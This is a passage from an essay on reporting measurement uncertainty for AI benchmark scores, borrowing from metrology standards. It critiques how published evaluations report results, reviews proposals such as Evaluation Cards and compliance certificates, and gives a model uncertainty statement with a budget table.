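The table describes the benchmarks' own procedures, and evaluators can go beyond them. Anyone with item-level results on MMLU can calculate the uncertainty from items. The prompt column is harder to fill in afterwards, because it requires running the other prompts.

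### How single results compare with the checklist

METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview does well against the checklist. METR defines the quantity, gives an estimate with a 95 percent interval, and explains what the interval covers. The result has no coverage factor because the interval is so asymmetric. ILAC (2020) allows for this in its calibration policy, noting that asymmetric uncertainties may need a format other than y ± U.

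METR falls short in the components row because it published the effects of its analysis choices separately from the interval. A laboratory following the GUM would turn each effect into a correction with its own uncertainty. Still, METR's readers have the information to do this themselves, which is the purpose of JCGM's test.

ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra specify the measurand well, since they name the harness and list the score at each level of reasoning effort. But the headline figure for each harness was the highest of six scores, and a report that gives such a figure should include that fact.

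Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements about capability thresholds fare worse, because without a measured value most of the checklist has nothing to apply to.

### Proposals to close the gap

*Evaluation Cards* tries to make omissions visible without asking developers to fill in another form. Its platform collects existing data and attaches four signals to each result: whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. It also replaces a bare benchmark name with a five-level path. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes an accuracy score on the advanced-mathematics part of MATH-500, a test in a collection run by Artificial Analysis. The path identifies the items and the metric, which are a good part of the measurand.

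The comparability signal is cruder. It flags scores that differ by more than 5 percent and ignores sampling variance. Suppose 5 percent means five percentage points, and two organisations each run the same model once on the same items, with the example's run noise. On a 50-item benchmark, the signal would flag their scores about a third of the time although nothing was wrong. On a 5,000-item benchmark, it would miss a real difference of three points, even though that is six times the standard uncertainty of the difference. A threshold of two standard uncertainties of the difference would fix both problems, but the platform can apply it only if evaluators publish their uncertainties.

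Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, borrow more directly from metrology. They propose that a compliance score, which combines measures of a model's accuracy, robustness and explainability, should come with a signed, machine-readable certificate, as a calibrated instrument does. The certificate would identify the model, data and test sample, then give each measure, the covariance between them, the combined score, its interval and the bootstrap settings. It would also give a due date for repeating the measurement.

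Their worked example is a simulation in which one checker authorises an AI agent's action and another verifies it afterwards. The combined score is 0.808, with a 95 percent interval from 0.768 to 0.847 and a repeat date ninety days later. If the threshold is 0.75, the action goes ahead because the whole interval is above it. If the threshold is 0.80, which falls inside the interval, the decision goes to someone else for review. This is a decision rule in the checklist's sense, with "undecided" as a third outcome.

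The certificate includes the covariance because both checks use the same test data. Ignoring it would narrow the interval by 11 percent, to between 0.773 and 0.843. That would change the verdict only for thresholds in two bands, each about 0.005 wide, so the covariance makes little difference in this example.

The formula for the score matters much more than the interval around it. When Sokolov and colleagues scored a credit-risk model on real lending data, one way of combining the measures gave 0.380 and another gave 0.699, while the widest interval was 0.075. Each formula defines a different measurand, so a certificate that gave the interval without the formula would be close to useless. The intervals cover only the test sample and the random perturbations used to test robustness. An uncertainty budget for an AI capability score would also need entries for the prompt, harness and grader,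 some of them Type B.

The expiry date is worth copying, since the provider may have changed the model by then.

### Reasons for not doing more

The objection about cost is strong for agents, because the wording test in the example took 10,000 extra calls, which would cost $20,000 at $2 per attempt. It is weak for the rest of the checklist. The item and run rows need only the 2,000 marks the evaluator already has, and defining the measurand, naming the judge and listing omissions are free. Anand makes the same point about disclosure. For the rows that cost money, Messing's safety experiment suggests that a modest design gets most of the gain. An evaluator who can't afford even that can set a reasoned bound or make a narrower claim.

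Laboratories can report an uncertainty for an AI evaluation score without first agreeing on the measurand, the quantity the score is meant to estimate. JCGM asks each laboratory to define what it measured, but doesn't require other laboratories to choose the same definition. Readers can then at least see when two scores estimate different things. Agreement would still be valuable, because two scores for different measurands can't be compared, however carefully each is reported.

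*Evaluation Cards* reports interviews with 12 people who use or produce evaluations. All the policy staff among them wanted clear takeaways because they have little time for technical detail. The platform therefore shows them a plain summary by default, with sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Calibration certificates can likewise be short, because JCGM lets them refer to a published document for the details, as long as that document is kept up to date. A leaderboard could print 0.706(41) instead of 0.706 and link to the uncertainty budget.

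Developers also have an incentive not to report uncertainty, because one who publishes ± 0.083 looks less sure of its model than a rival who publishes nothing. Anand has some evidence that more open papers report more reliable improvements. Among 35 claimed improvements in papers that named both the judge and the number of items, 40 percent were larger than the smallest difference that MT-Bench, a common test, could detect. Among 25 in papers that did not name both, 24 percent were. But the 16-point difference has a standard uncertainty of about 12 points, so it could easily be chance, and most of the claims came from tests other than MT-Bench.

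Accreditation deals with this incentive in calibration. ILAC's policy forbids a laboratory to report a smaller uncertainty than the one its accreditation covers, so it can't make itself look better by leaving out a component. AI evaluators could agree on a minimum list of components, which would make it easier to publish intervals that include all of them, because other evaluators' intervals would be wide too.

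### A model statement for the example

JCGM gives a sample sentence for reporting a 100-gram mass, and UKAS's *Reporting Calibration Results* (2021) has standard wording for certificates with k = 2. Adapted to the example, the statement reads:

> The model's expected accuracy is 0.706 ± 0.083. This is its accuracy over questions like these 400, as a careful expert would mark it, averaged over reasonable prompt wordings and harnesses. The number after ± is an expanded uncertainty U = k × u_c, with u_c = 0.0415 and k = 2, and defines an interval with a level of confidence of about 95 percent.

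The combined standard uncertainty has a third digit here so that doubling it gives 0.083. JCGM permits extra digits to avoid rounding errors. The rest of the checklist fits in a table.

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Conditions of the test | Model, harness and grader versions, settings and dates; one prompt; five runs per item; cheating counts as failure, and reviewers found none |
| Raw score | 0.700 (1,400 of 2,000 answers passed) |
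| Corrections | +0.006 for grader error, from 200 hand-marked answers; zero for items, runs, wording and harness |
| Type A components (contribution to the score) | Items 0.0202; prompt wording 0.0184; items × wordings 0.0102; runs 0.0066; grader's true-positive rate 0.0153; grader's true-negative rate 0.0134 |
| Type B component | Harness 0.0204, from limits of ±0.03 based on a comparison of four older models |
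| Choice of k | About 60 effective degrees of freedom, treating the harness limits as exact |
| Correlations | Taken as zero; the hand-marked answers are part of the raw score, so the uncertainty is slightly too large |
| Measurement model | Y = (S + δ_R + δ_I + δ_P + δ_H + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1), with the items × wordings effect included in δ_I |
| Not included | Changes in the provider's servers from day to day; whether the questions test the capability that the benchmark is named after |
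| Supporting files | All 12,000 marks, the six prompts, the hand-marked answers and the analysis code |

The figure of 60 is lower than the 80 in the earlier budget because the crossed experiment estimates the wording component by subtracting one mean square from another, which leaves that component with only about 2.4 degrees of freedom. The exact coverage factor is still 2.00.

An evaluator who makes the narrow claim has to change the measurand in the sentence as well as the uncertainty.
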